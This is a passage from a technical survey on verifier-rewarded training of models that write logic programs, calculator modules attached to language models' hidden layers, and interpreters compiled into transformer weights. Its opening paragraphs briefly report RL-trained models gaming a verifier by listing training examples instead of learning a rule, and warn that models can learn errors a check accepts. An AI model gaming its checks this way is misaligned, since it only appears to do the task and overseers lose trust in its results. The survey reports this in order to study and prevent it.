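A fixed answer is easy to copy into a program, so one remedy is to change the problem after the model has written its program. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, did this for a task where a model must find a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west. Models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes listed the eastbound trains by name instead, and passed a check that looked only at the given trains. Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and ran the same program again, so that a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car" still worked but a list of the old names failed. In their training experiment, using this stricter check as the reward kept the model from learning the shortcut.

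A similar check for word problems could change the numbers in the program. If the program about Louise states as a fact that she needs 60 cakes, changing 60 to 120 should change the result from 10 to 20. The program `solve(C) :- C = 10` has no such fact, so it would earn no reward.

Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, go further and reward the translation itself. They first fine-tune a model to call the solvers, using 1,260 synthetic problems with correct solver programs. They then train it with reinforcement learning on puzzles in which it must decide whether all the conditions can hold together. Another program makes the puzzles from known logical formulas, and a language model turns each condition into English.

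A model could get half of these questions right by guessing. Sun and Meel therefore give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and slightly less than −1 for a wrong answer, so that guessing loses points on average. The model earns another point if its formula is equivalent to the original. Suppose the original is "A or B, and not A", and the model writes "A or B, and not B". Both formulas have a solution, so the model correctly answers yes. The SMT solver Z3 then looks for truth values that satisfy one formula but not the other. It finds that A false and B true satisfies only the original, so the model does not get the extra point.

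Sun and Meel report substantial gains on these puzzles and on other kinds of logic problems. The equivalence check rejects wrong formulas that happen to give the right answer, which an answer-only reward would accept, but it needs the correct formula for every training problem. Puzzles made from formulas come with one, but contracts and medical guidelines do not. For such texts, a check will sometimes accept a wrong translation. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) warns that if the model learns to make the errors that a check accepts, its average reward can rise while its performance on the real task falls.

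### One score for a whole program

Even a perfect check usually returns one number for a whole program. If the model writes the program for Weng's pay but leaves out the division by 60, GRPO lowers the probability of every token in it, including the correct ones. Other attempts that include the division raise the probability of those same tokens. Over many attempts, the effects on the shared tokens roughly cancel, and the main remaining effect is to make the division more likely. Unlike a supervised example, the single number doesn't directly show which line was wrong.

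This becomes a serious obstacle with longer programs. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026), which trains models to write programs for optimisation solvers, rewards a response for correctness only when the complete program gives the right result. Suppose a problem has 20 constraints and the model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Only about 1 per cent of its programs will be entirely correct, and there is a 91 per cent chance that a group of eight attempts will contain no correct program. The model can nearly solve the problem but gets almost no signal to help it improve. Sun and Meel's equivalence point has the same weakness, because a formula with one wrong condition scores no higher on it than a formula with ten.

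### Scarce programs and slow ones

Language models' training data contains much less Prolog than Python, and Pennino and colleagues present reinforcement learning as a way to make up for this. Their results support the claim for models that already know some Prolog. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 0.35 to 0.78. Without an example in the prompt, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, stayed at zero because it never wrote a correct program for the reward to reinforce. With one worked example, it began to learn but reached only 0.13.

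A broader experiment also suggests that the method has limits. *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (2026) describes training a model with 9 billion parameters to translate programs between languages, with a reward for translations that pass their tests. The reported success rate rose from 29.9 to 86.8 per cent for Ruby and from 40.5 to 78.9 per cent for Julia, mostly because more of the programs ran at all. It rose only from 32.0 to 35.1 per cent for OCaml and fell from 29.5 to 27.0 per cent for Racket, probably because the model did not know these languages well enough. Racket is a dialect of Lisp, a language in which Pennino and colleagues' model improved from 0.572 to 0.876 on school maths. Success on short arithmetic programs may therefore be weak evidence of success on larger programs in the same language.

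Running the programs also takes time. Liang and colleagues found that querying Freebase was the slowest part of their training, and used 100 copies of the network and 50 database servers to keep one training process supplied. Most Prolog programs for school maths finish almost at once, but a program stuck in a loop runs until the five-second limit. A thousand of these would occupy one processor core for 83 minutes. The programs are independent, so many engines can run side by side, and an engine is called only once per program instead of once per token. Problems that need a long search, for which a solver is most useful, are harder to accommodate because a short time limit would also stop correct programs.

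## Exact modules attached to a language model's hidden layers, 2023 to 2026

A model that writes a program or a tool call produces it one token at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the network. Working without the tool can take far more tokens. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models without long reasoning did very poorly at multiplication and division, while reasoning models spent 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. Some researchers have therefore attached an exact module to the network itself. The hidden states determine what the module computes, so the model does not have to write a call.

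Most of these modules do arithmetic, which is much simpler than a Prolog search because every calculation has one answer and takes a predictable amount of time. But an exact calculator still blocks the gradient, as a Prolog engine does.

### A calculator inside Llama

Dietz and Klakow (*IGC*, 2025) inserted an "Integrated Gated Calculator" into Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, to answer arithmetic questions such as "What is 324 times 87332?" They left the model's own weights unchanged and placed the calculator after layer 1 because early layers gave the best results.

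1. Llama splits the numbers into the tokens `324`, `873` and `32`, and layer 1 computes a hidden state for each.
2. The module waits until the user's message ends. It then uses attention to find the tokens that describe the calculation, and turns their hidden states into probabilities for the operator and for each digit.
3. The module takes the most probable operator and digits, and the GPU multiplies the two numbers exactly, which gives 28,295,568.
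4. The module adds this result to the hidden states of the tokens that follow. A learned weight for each token, the gate, sets how much the result changes it. The remaining layers then turn the altered hidden states into the digits of the answer.

The calculation runs once, and the module stores the result for the rest of the answer.

The module has a fixed slot for each digit, and the order of the slots mattered. Llama groups digits in threes from the left, so the fourth digit of a number is always at the start of the second token. Dietz and Klakow therefore put the leading digit in the first slot and gave every slot an eleventh option to mark that the number has ended. When they lined numbers up from the right, as people do on paper, a digit's slot depended on the number's length. Many of those versions failed to learn or did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

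The third step blocks the gradient, like the choice between `bob` and `rob` in the blurred family record. Dietz and Klakow deal with this by training the two sides of the calculator separately. The output side learns from the model's normal loss, whose gradient reaches the gates and stops there. The input side learns from a second loss, which compares the operator and numbers the module reads with the correct ones labeled in each training example. During training, the output side also receives the correct result, so it can start learning before the input side reads accurately.

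These labels cost nothing when software generates the problems from templates. For word problems, Dietz and Klakow suggest creating them with Toolformer's method.

The module has 17 million parameters, about 0.2 per cent of the size of Llama. Training it on 10,000 examples took two to four days on one GPU. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a benchmark with numbers of up to five digits. The fine-tuned model has the same number of added parameters and the same training data, but no calculator. PaLM, a Google model with 535 billion parameters, had only a few examples in its prompt.

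| Operation | Llama, fine-tuned | PaLM | Llama with the calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95 | 94 | 99 |
| Subtraction | 88 | 96 | 99 |
| Multiplication | 22 | 91 | 99 |
| Division | 75 | 97 | 98 |

The calculator is exact, so the errors in the remaining 1 or 2 per cent of answers must come from reading the problem or writing the answer. Dietz and Klakow attribute the slightly lower score for division to the benchmark's numbers, which were chosen differently from those in their training data.

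Dietz and Klakow also tried adding a trainable shortcut from the input side to the output side that bypasses the calculator, so that the gradient of the normal loss could reach the input side. Results varied widely between runs and ended lower than without the shortcut. The shortcut without a calculator did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Dietz and Klakow suspect that the shortcut learns faster than the path through the calculator but does not generalize to new numbers. De Jong and Sha saw a similar early lead keep neural theorem provers from learning rules. A gradient that bypasses an exact module may therefore train the network to do without the module.

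The calculator runs exactly once per training example, so a problem with several steps must be split into several examples. The maximum number length is also fixed before training, at ten digits in this version. All the problems were simple instructions such as "Calculate 837 + 32". Dietz and Klakow did not test word problems, where the model must first work out which operation applies. They propose including the module in pretraining so that the rest of the network can learn to represent numbers in a form the module can read.

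### Learning the operation from the answer

In *OccamLLM*, Dugan, Jiménez-Benetó and colleagues (2024) had already connected Llama 3 to an exact calculator without labelling the operations. Their system keeps less of the process inside the network, because the hidden states determine only the operation, from a list of ten that includes square roots and sines. Ordinary software finds the most recent numbers in the text, and the system inserts the result. If a story mentions 6 apples and 7 more, the system adds the numbers and inserts 13. A second small network, the switch, determines at every token whether the next piece of text comes from the language model or the calculator, so the system can calculate again if someone eats two of the apples in the next sentence.

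To train the choice of operation, the software samples several operations, runs them, and gives each a reward *R* of 1 if it produces the right answer and 0 otherwise. The loss is

*L* = −Σ *R*(*f*) log *P*(*f*) / Σ *R*(*f*)

where the sums run over the sampled operations *f*, and *P*(*f*) is the probability that the network gives to each. This is a variant of the score-function gradient used to train models on their own Prolog programs. If only addition gives 13, the loss is −log *P*(addition), whether one sample in ten was addition or five were. The division by Σ *R*(*f*) thus keeps the signal strong even when the right operation is rare, as long as at least one sample finds it. Neural Symbolic Machines had the opposite problem, since a correct program with a low probability hardly affected the average gradient.

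The right operation is easy to find by chance, because two numbers and ten operations allow only about 30 different calculations. Training the switch to detect when a calculation is needed is harder. Dugan and colleagues trained it on text in which every token had a label.

With OccamLLM's calculator, Llama solved all 9,000 single-operation test problems. GPT-4o averaged 39.5 per cent without tools and got none of the seven-digit multiplications right. With a code interpreter it reached 99.8 per cent, but it wrote more than 54 tokens per problem on average, whereas OccamLLM produced the result in one pass. Newer models would narrow the gap in accuracy but would still have to write the code.

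This version could not evaluate expressions such as 3 + 5 + 7, which need two operations. A larger module, limited to the four basic operations, could combine up to three of them and got 96.1 per cent of the longest expressions right. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter system did worse than plain Llama, apparently because the switch called the calculator at the wrong moments in unfamiliar text. The language model also sometimes added extra digits to a correct result. Dugan and colleagues stopped this by having the software insert line breaks and a full stop after each number.

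### Modules made of network layers

A module can also consist of network layers, which lets gradients pass through it. *Mastering Symbolic Operations* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses small transformers with compiled weights, each of which carries out one rule, such as subtraction or reversing a string. These modules and the language model generate the answer together, token by token. An active module gives its token a score of 1, while the language model's scores are all below 1, so the module's token is always selected. In one example, the language model would have answered 148,843 for 364,425 − 216,582, and the subtraction module corrects this to 147,843.

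Because their weights are compiled, the modules need no training examples. A large language model creates a new module by writing 20 candidate programs for the compiler, and the software keeps those that pass a few tests. In experiments with problems of up to 40 digits, the modules were nearly perfect at every length, whereas a fine-tuned model did well only on the lengths in its training data. However, the modules join the language model at its output, so they correct the text but do not place a result in the middle layers for later reasoning.

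In *Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, Bounsi, Markeeva and colleagues (2024) connected a graph neural network to a language model's hidden layers. The graph network represents a problem as a set of linked nodes and repeatedly updates each node's vector using the vectors of the others. They first trained it to imitate 30 standard algorithms, including sorting and searching, and then froze it. They then added cross-attention layers to a small language model with 70 million parameters, so that each token could draw on the graph network's vectors as it ordinarily draws on other tokens. They trained the language model and the new layers with the normal next-token loss.

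The graph network in this system only imitates the algorithms, so no part of the system is exact. However, it handles problems larger than those in training better than a transformer does. After training on sizes up to 12, the combined model beat the plain transformer by more than 20 percentage points on several groups of algorithms at sizes not used in training. Adding the graph network did not help with four tasks, including binary search, that involve finding a position in a list.

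The gradient causes no difficulty here because information flows only from the graph network to the language model. The software supplies every problem both as text and as a graph, so the language model doesn't have to translate the text into the module's input, the step at which most solver systems fail.

### A computer that passes gradients

Saldyt and Kambhampati (2024), in *Augmenting Language Models With Composable Differentiable Libraries*, attached a small simulated computer near the end of Llama 3.2. The computer has memory, an instruction counter and a library of compiled programs. The language model chooses the computer's input and is trained on final answers alone. Every choice in the computer is a set of probabilities, so when the probability is spread over several instructions, the computer runs all of them and mixes the results.

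Suppose the input is "Add 3 and 4", and the model reads the first number as 3 with probability 0.8 and as 5 with probability 0.2, but is certain about the operation and the second number. The computer looks up both sums in a table and returns 7 with probability 0.8 and 9 with probability 0.2. If the label is 7, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, and raising the probability of 3 lowers the loss. The model thus learns to read the number without a label for it, as DeepProbLog learns to recognize digits from their sums. When all the probabilities are 0 or 1, the computer is exact.

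Llama learned to use this calculator perfectly on the numbers from 0 to 255. The method does not extend to much larger numbers, because the table for one operation needs an entry for every combination of two inputs and an output, or about 17 million entries for 256 numbers and a million billion for 100,000. An arithmetic circuit built from smooth versions of "and", "or" and "not" needs far less storage but was harder to train. Saldyt and Kambhampati therefore suggest training with a table and replacing it with an ordinary calculator once the model supplies the right inputs.

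Sorting went much worse. Although the library contained a correct sorting program, the system sorted only 37 per cent of 8-letter strings and 33 per cent of 12-letter strings. The program often runs for hundreds of steps, and the gradient has to pass back through each one as if it were another layer. Saldyt and Kambhampati mainly blame the input, since one Llama token can contain several letters and the model has to separate them with only the sorted string as a guide. A test with a tiny network partly supports them, because longer programs were not always harder to learn through. The network computed number sequences with 46 per cent accuracy when the program took 32 steps and 100 per cent when it took 48.

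### Logic operations in a small transformer

The work closest to logic is *Predicate Neuron* (Konstantoulas, Loi and Sgarbas, October 2026), which presents a layer for truth values. Each neuron takes two numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and 1 and applies one of three operations: *ab* for "and", *a* + *b* − *ab* for "or", or *a* + *b* − 2*ab* for "one but not both". For inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, these give 0.72, 0.98 and 0.26.

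A single trainable number selects the operation, which is "and" below 0.25, "or" from 0.25 to 0.75, and "one but not both" above 0.75. Moving the number from 0.10 to 0.11 doesn't change the output, so the true gradient is zero. The backward pass instead uses a smooth mixture of the three operations, much as solver layers combine an exact forward pass with a substitute gradient.

Konstantoulas and colleagues put the layer into a transformer with 2.9 million parameters and trained it on Wikipedia text. The average loss was 3.819 with the layer and 3.869 without it. This is weak evidence that the layer helps with language, because the difference is smaller than the ±0.089 variation they report for the ordinary transformer, and the version with the layer had about 83,000 more parameters. It also took 26 per cent longer to train. The neurons did better on pure logic, where they learned to tell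 whether 20 inputs contain an odd number of 1s.

The layer has no variables and no unification, so McCarthy's objection to the networks of the 1980s applies to it as well.

| Module | What is exact | What training adjusts | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated calculator | The calculation | The reading of the problem, and the gates | Labelled calculations for the input side, the normal loss for the output side |
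| OccamLLM | The calculation | The choice of operation, and the switch | Correct answers for the operation, labelled tokens for the switch |
| Compiled rule modules | Each module's rule | Nothing in the modules | None needed for the modules |
| Graph network with cross-attention | Nothing | The graph network first, then the language model and the connection | Runs of known algorithms, then the normal loss |
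| Compiled library | The programs, if every choice is certain | All the language model's weights | Final answers |
| Predicate Neuron | The choice of operation | The whole network | The normal loss, with a substitute gradient |

### What a Prolog engine would need

As of late 2026, no published system appears to have replaced the calculator with a Prolog engine. *On the (Intuitionistic) Logic of Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a growing body of work in which the language model translates text and passes the translation to an outside engine. *PrologMCP* (2026) likewise offers Prolog to models as a tool. SMTLayer put a solver inside a network, but it used a formula fixed in advance and no large language model. The rest of this section is therefore analysis based on the designs above, not on experiments with Prolog.

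The gain from moving Prolog queries into the hidden layers would probably be smaller than the gain for arithmetic without tools. A query such as `grandparent(ann, W)` takes perhaps ten tokens to write, so moving it saves little unless a text needs a great many queries. A stronger reason, which Dietz and Klakow give for pretraining with a calculator, is that a model that always has exact answers available might not learn to guess them.

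The calculator fills a fixed set of slots with digits. A simple query could also use slots, one for the relation and one for each argument, but lists and nested terms can be any size, so no fixed number of slots is enough. The module could instead produce the query symbol by symbol until it reaches an end mark, but that would amount to writing a tool call internally, in about as many steps. Names are also difficult to encode, because there are only ten digits but a user can mention a new person at any time. Attention could point to the token where the name occurs instead of choosing from a list. If "Ann" and "her" referred to the same person, they would then have to lead to the same constant, or the engine could not unify them.

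Reading at layer 1 would hardly be enough for this, because working out who "her" refers to takes more layers than identifying the digits of a token such as `873`. Since the module changes only later tokens, it could read from a late layer and write to an early one. Training would then need a second pass, because it normally processes all of a text's tokens together, one layer at a time.

The module also needs a source of facts and rules. If they are in a fixed database, the module only has to read the query. Dietz and Klakow suggest replacing their calculator with a lookup table, which would be the simplest case, a database of facts without rules. If the rules are in the user's message, the module has to translate the whole program, and an error would be harder to notice than in a written program. The software could at least record each program and query in readable form before running it.

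A query can have any number of results, including none, whereas a calculation has one. The cross-attention that Bounsi and colleagues used would suit this well, since tokens can attend to any number of vectors. Failure would need its own signal, because otherwise the later layers could not distinguish a query with no answer from one that the engine never finished.

Every multiplication in the gated calculator takes about the same time, so a GPU can process many examples together. Recursive Prolog queries vary far more in running time, and the whole batch would have to wait for the slowest. A Prolog engine would need tabling and a limit on its steps. Making the engine differentiable, as Saldyt and Kambhampati did with their computer, would add something like a layer for every inference. The company Percepta instead wrote an interpreter into a transformer's weights.

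Training the gated calculator requires the correct calculation for every example, and training a Prolog module the same way would require the correct query. Training with rewards, as in OccamLLM, would remove this requirement, but OccamLLM chose among only about 30 calculations. In a database with 20 relations and 1,000 people, there are 40,000 queries that name one person and ask for the other person in a single relation. Chaining two relations, as the grandparent rule does, raises this to 1.6 million. Random sampling would almost never find the correct query, and some wrong queries would earn the reward by accident, as some programs did in Neural Symbolic Machines.

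Training could start with synthetic examples whose queries are known, then refine the module with rewards, as in Sun and Meel's training with SAT solvers. Another option, based on Saldyt and Kambhampati's idea of swapping modules, is to train the network first with a probabilistic engine on a small database, where a gradient is available, and then switch to an ordinary Prolog engine with the same inputs. This would work only if the network had not learned a reasoning shortcut that happened to fit the small database.

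## Interpreters and circuits written into transformer weights, 2021 to 2026

A Prolog engine inside a language model must keep running until its search ends, with each step depending on the one before, whereas a calculator performs one operation and returns the result. Some researchers have built machines that can run this way out of transformer layers. These machines use compiled weights, which a compiler computes from a program without training. Hölldobler and Kalinke also derived weights from rules in 1994, but their network needed a unit for every statement. Several of the newer machines have a memory that programs can read and write, so the same weights can run many different programs.

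### How a program becomes weights

In each transformer layer, attention fetches information from other tokens, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token's hidden state separately. Both add their results to the hidden state. The Towards Data Science article *I Built a Tiny Computer Inside a Transformer* compares the entries of the hidden state to a processor's registers, the attention heads to lookup tables, and each layer to one machine step.

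An attention head uses its weights to compute a key and a value vector from each token's hidden state, and a query vector from the current token's hidden state. It scores each key by taking its dot product with the query, then averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys score higher. Compiled networks often use hard attention, which returns only the value whose key scores highest, or the plain average of the tied values if several keys share the highest score.

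Two layers of hard attention can answer the query `grandparent(ann, W)`. Suppose `parent(ann, bob)` and `parent(bob, cal)` are each a single token, followed by a token for the query, and the vectors for Ann, Bob and Cal are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

1. In the first layer, the key of each fact is the parent and the value is the child. The query is Ann's vector, so the first fact scores 1 and the second scores 0. The head fetches Bob's vector and adds it to some unused entries of the last token's hidden state.
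2. In the second layer, the keys and values are the same, but the query comes from those new entries. Bob's vector now matches the second fact, and the head fetches Cal's.

The compiler only has to choose weights of 0 and 1 that copy the right entries to the right places. But if Ann has a second child, Dee, two facts tie in the first layer, and the head returns the average of the two names, which doesn't represent anyone. Prolog would take the first child and record a choice point.

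The feed-forward network does the logic and arithmetic. Its basic operation is relu(*a*), which is *a* if *a* is positive and 0 otherwise. For two inputs that are each 0 or 1, relu(*a* + *b* − 1) computes "and". Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, give a formula for a threshold unit like McCulloch and Pitts's, with a whole-number input *z* and a threshold *θ*:

relu(*z* − *θ* + 1) − relu(*z* − *θ*)

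With a threshold of 5, an input of 7 gives 3 − 2 = 1, and an input of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0.

In 2021, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav published RASP, a programming language whose basic operations correspond to those of a transformer. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. They built it to give interpretability researchers networks whose inner workings are known in advance.

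### Loops and traces

In the grandparent example, a query about great-grandparents would take a third layer. A network compiled this way can follow a chain of deductions only as far as its number of layers allows. Cleverer designs can follow longer chains with the same number of layers, but Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, points out a general limit. A single pass through a fixed number of layers, at the precision networks use, can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of threshold units whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. Most complexity theorists believe that this class excludes general deduction, even from Horn rules without variables. Full Prolog is certainly outside it, since its searches can be arbitrarily long or never end.

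A fixed network can run a long computation if it runs many times. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, by Angeliki Giannou and colleagues (2023), feeds the network's output back in as its next input, which contains both the instructions and the memory. According to *Loom* (2026), this fixed-depth transformer can execute SUBLEQ, a language whose single instruction subtracts one memory cell from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. That instruction is enough to express any computation, but the memory is limited to the size of the input. *Loom* describes a newer machine that also keeps its program and data in a state of fixed size.

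A network can also write out its intermediate steps in the text it generates. Earlier proofs that this allows any computation relied on Turing machines, which have to move along a tape to reach a distant memory cell, so a program of *t* steps could need about *t*² tokens. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* that simulating an ordinary computer directly takes far fewer. In one of their constructions, the number of tokens per instruction grows with the square of the word length (the number of bits in a memory cell), or in proportion to the word length without multiplication and division.

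### Percepta's interpreter

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a practical machine of this kind, a model whose weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly. Christos Tzamos and colleagues built it at the AI company Percepta, whose blog dates the post to 11 March (*Field Notes*, 2026). WebAssembly is a low-level instruction set to which programs in C and many other languages can be compiled. To add 3 and 5, the model receives or writes a program of four instructions: load 3, load 5, add them, and output the result. Each instruction has a name and four bytes of data.

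The machine keeps intermediate results on a stack, a list to which it adds and removes items at one end. It executes the program by generating further tokens:

1. The first instruction puts 3 on the stack. The model generates the four bytes of the number and a token recording that the stack has grown by one.
2. The second instruction does the same with 5.
3. The `add` instruction fetches both numbers, generates the four bytes of 8, and records that the stack has shrunk by one, since one number has replaced two.
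4. The model outputs 8 and halts.

Each instruction takes at most five tokens. The model cannot change a token it has already generated, so the list of tokens, called the trace, only grows. The attention heads retrieve the machine's current contents from the trace.

Some heads compute running totals. If all the keys are the same, attention returns the plain average of the values. For example, if the changes in stack depth so far are +1, +1 and −1, their average is 1/3, and multiplying this by the number of entries, 3, gives a depth of 1.

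Other heads fetch the value stored at a given memory address. Each write to address *j* has the two-number key (2*j*, −*j*²), and a request for address *i* has the query (*i*, 1). The score is then

2*ij* − *j*² = *i*² − (*i* − *j*)²

The last term is zero when *j* equals *i* and lowers the score for every other address, so the right address always has the highest score. For *i* = 3, addresses 1 to 4 score 5, 8, 9 and 8. Tzamos's post prints the second number of the key as *j*² without the minus sign, which would give the largest address the highest score for every query.

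If a program writes to address 3 twice, the two keys tie, and hard attention would average the old value with the new one. One remedy is to add a small bonus, which grows with each write, to the second number of the key. Wrong addresses always score at least 1 less than the right one, so a bonus that stays below 1 only affects the choice between writes to the same address. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) instead defines an attention head that returns the latest value whose key matches exactly, or zeros if no key matches.

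Rounding also limits the size of the memory. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers cannot represent every whole number above about 16.8 million, the square of 4,096. For addresses above 4,096, the scores of neighbouring cells can round to the same number, so a large memory needs more precise arithmetic or a different way to encode addresses.

### Searching the trace quickly

Normal attention compares each query with every earlier token, which would take about 500 billion comparisons per head over a trace of a million tokens. The two-number keys allow a much faster search. With the keys plotted as points on a plane, the highest-scoring key is the point furthest in the direction of the query. That point is always a corner of the convex hull, the tightest outline without dents that encloses all the points. Since the corners have a fixed order around the outline, the software can find the right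 one by repeatedly halving the range, so each search takes about 20 comparisons for a million entries.

Memory lookups are faster because the scores rise to a single peak and then fall, as in 5, 8, 9, 8. The hull doesn't exclude any addresses, because the keys all lie on a parabola and each one is a corner of the hull. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, which describes an independent rebuild by austegard.com, reports lookups measured at 35 times as fast with 50,000 entries and calls the hull a slightly misleading explanation.

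Percepta's transformer has seven layers, 36 entries in each hidden state and 18 attention heads per layer, for a total of about 64,000 weights excluding the vocabulary. Tzamos reports speeds above 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. In the main demonstration, the model ran a compiled Sudoku solver on a famously hard puzzle by Arto Inkala and solved it in under three minutes, or about 5 million tokens at 30,000 tokens per second. Unlike a trained network, the model is guaranteed to give the correct result on every puzzle if the solver program is correct and the interpreter makes no mistakes.

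Tzamos compares the fast search with normal attention but not with an ordinary WebAssembly runtime, the natural alternative. In the Sudoku test by Wang, Vijayakumar and colleagues, Z3 took 0.05 seconds per puzzle. The puzzles and methods differ, so the exact ratio means little, but running a solver inside a transformer is clearly much slower than running it directly.

The code that Percepta had made public by 25 March compiles programs directly into weights, so the interpreter is not trained, although the post also says that it "learns", which could suggest training. The file list of *mlx-transformer-vm*, another programmer's partial copy, includes the expected stages of a compiler. Software describes the interpreter as a graph of simple operations, schedules them, and calculates the weights.

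An AI system working for the software architect who runs austegard.com built its version from the blog post alone. It has 12 instructions and 964 compiled parameters, and it matched a conventional interpreter token for token on every test program, including Fibonacci numbers and multiplication by repeated addition. The rebuild supports the method on a small scale, but it didn't repeat the Sudoku run. A network of the same kind trained by gradient descent learned to fetch both numbers from the stack perfectly but could not reliably add them. Xu and colleagues later trained a transformer to run MicroPy, which suggests that the problem was this particular training setup.

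### Circuits inside pretrained language models

Percepta's model is only an interpreter and cannot process English. Sah compiled arithmetic directly into two pretrained language models, Granite 4.2 with 3 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 4 billion. Overwriting existing entries in a hidden state would damage what the model has learned, so Sah added new entries for the circuits to use and left the original weights in place. This expanded Qwen's hidden state from 2,560 entries to 5,115.

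The main difficulty is normalization, which Tracr's small networks leave out. Before each part of a layer, a pretrained model rescales the whole hidden state to a standard size. The scaling factor depends on the text and can vary more than 250-fold, so a stored 7 might reach the circuit as 0.7 or 70. Sah stores a reference value of 1 next to each number. Both change by the same factor, so dividing the number by the reference recovers the 7, whether as 0.7 divided by 0.1 or 70 divided by 10. A feed-forward network has no division operation, but Sah shows how to approximate one closely by adding the outputs of many units with different sensitivities. Adding entries to the hidden state also changes the scale of the original ones, which a fixed factor corrects.

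The circuits add, subtract and multiply numbers of up to six digits, but they can't multiply two six-digit numbers because the product is too large. For comparison, Sah fine-tuned the same models on 12,800 arithmetic examples by training a small set of added weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 1,200 problems.

| Model | Compiled circuit | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | 99.17 | 42.2 |
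| Qwen3.5 4B | 100.00 | 61.7 |

Granite's score reflects ten errors. They came from rounding, since they disappeared when the circuit ran with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The fine-tuning lasted only 400 steps. Longer training might have raised its scores but could not have guaranteed an exact answer.

The added circuits seem to do little harm to the models' use of language. Sah specified in advance 14 comparisons with the original models, each with a limit on how much accuracy could fall, and the modified models passed all of them. The circuits never switched on in 11,134 cases outside their task. After giving an answer mid-sentence, the modified models returned to ordinary prose 98 to 100 per cent of the time, while the fine-tuned models never did.

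Sah also compiled circuits for small logical formulas, and one circuit was right in all 1,728 test cases, each with three variables, negated or not. The compiler sets a size limit for these formulas in advance, as it does for the arithmetic. Sah states that unbounded loops need a trace.

### A processor that keeps its memory in the model

In *Qwenputer*, Agrawal (2026) compiled a whole processor into Qwen3.5 4B. The processor uses RISC-V, an open instruction set found in many real chips, and occupies 11 extra layers in front of the model's original 32. It runs C programs and MicroPython, a small version of the Python interpreter.

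Qwenputer's memory uses Gated DeltaNet, a type of layer that Qwen already has. Such a layer keeps a table of fixed size and updates it with every token, instead of looking back at all earlier tokens. The contents of a learned table would normally blend and fade, but the compiler sets the weights so that nothing fades and each write affects exactly one row. If row 5 holds 12 and the program writes 40 there, the layer adds 40 − 12 to that row and 0 to all the others. This memory lets a computation continue from one token to the next. Sah's circuits use the same type of layer but clear the table at every token, which keeps them within the fixed-depth limit.

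When Qwen needs a calculation, it writes a request in its usual format for tool calls. The processor layers run the calculation and write the response. OpenNET's *Qwenputer* (2026) reports that the processor passes the official RISC-V tests. technews's *Qwenputerの中身をほどく* (2026) reports that a comparison with a reference machine found no mismatches in about 230,000 outputs.

Agrawal describes Qwenputer as working without an external runtime or tools. That is true of the calculations, but according to a Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum, *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026), the model also needs a driver program that loads the processor's basic software into its memory and hides the tokens of the running calculation from Qwen's own layers. On sets of 40 arithmetic questions, Qwenputer scored 97.5 to 100 per cent, and ordinary Qwen with a Python tool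 scored 95 to 100 per cent. Their lowest scores differ by one question, so the two are about equally accurate. The modified model takes up 18.8 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the original.

Running software on an embedded processor is also slow. QwenPU, an extension of Qwenputer, can run a tiny language model that writes stories, but it needs about 25,000 tokens of internal work for each character. Chawla and Dhiman instead compiled a story generator directly into transformer layers, which needs one token per character. They first trained the generator with the straight-through estimator, using only whole-number weights and threshold units, so that the compiled copy could reproduce it exactly.

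Their generator predicts text less well than the one on QwenPU, with a loss of 1.145 bits per character compared with 0.894. With Qwen3.5 0.8B as the host, the 40 added layers and wider hidden states bring the file to 18.1 gigabytes, more than ten times the size of the host alone. The modified host still gave the same continuation as before for 15 of 16 prompts.

| System | Compiled into the weights | Where changing data are kept | Limit on the number of steps | Also a language model? |
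|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tzamos | WebAssembly interpreter | The trace | None, while there is storage for the trace | No |
| Sah | Arithmetic and logic circuits | New entries in the hidden state | Fixed by the number of layers | Yes |
| Agrawal | RISC-V processor | Gated DeltaNet tables | None, but the memory has a fixed size | Yes |
| Chawla and Dhiman | Story generator | Gated DeltaNet tables | One fixed calculation per character | Yes |

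### Running Prolog on such a machine

Nobody appears to have published a run of a Prolog engine on compiled weights, but there is no obstacle in principle. Some Prolog engines are written in C, and SWI-Prolog has a WebAssembly version for web browsers. That version is large, so a smaller engine would be more realistic. The closest precedent is MicroPython on Qwenputer, since MicroPython is also an interpreter for a high-level language.

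Such an engine would overcome the problem of fixed vectors. A nested term would be a set of memory cells that refer to each other, as in any Prolog system, so it could grow until memory ran out. The engine would unify two variables by writing to a cell. Backtracking would also work, even though a trace only grows. In the example where the program lists Dee as Ann's first child, the engine writes `dee` to the cell for Y. When that choice fails, it writes a mark meaning "no value", and later `bob`. The lookup returns the latest entry for the cell, so the failed attempt has no effect.

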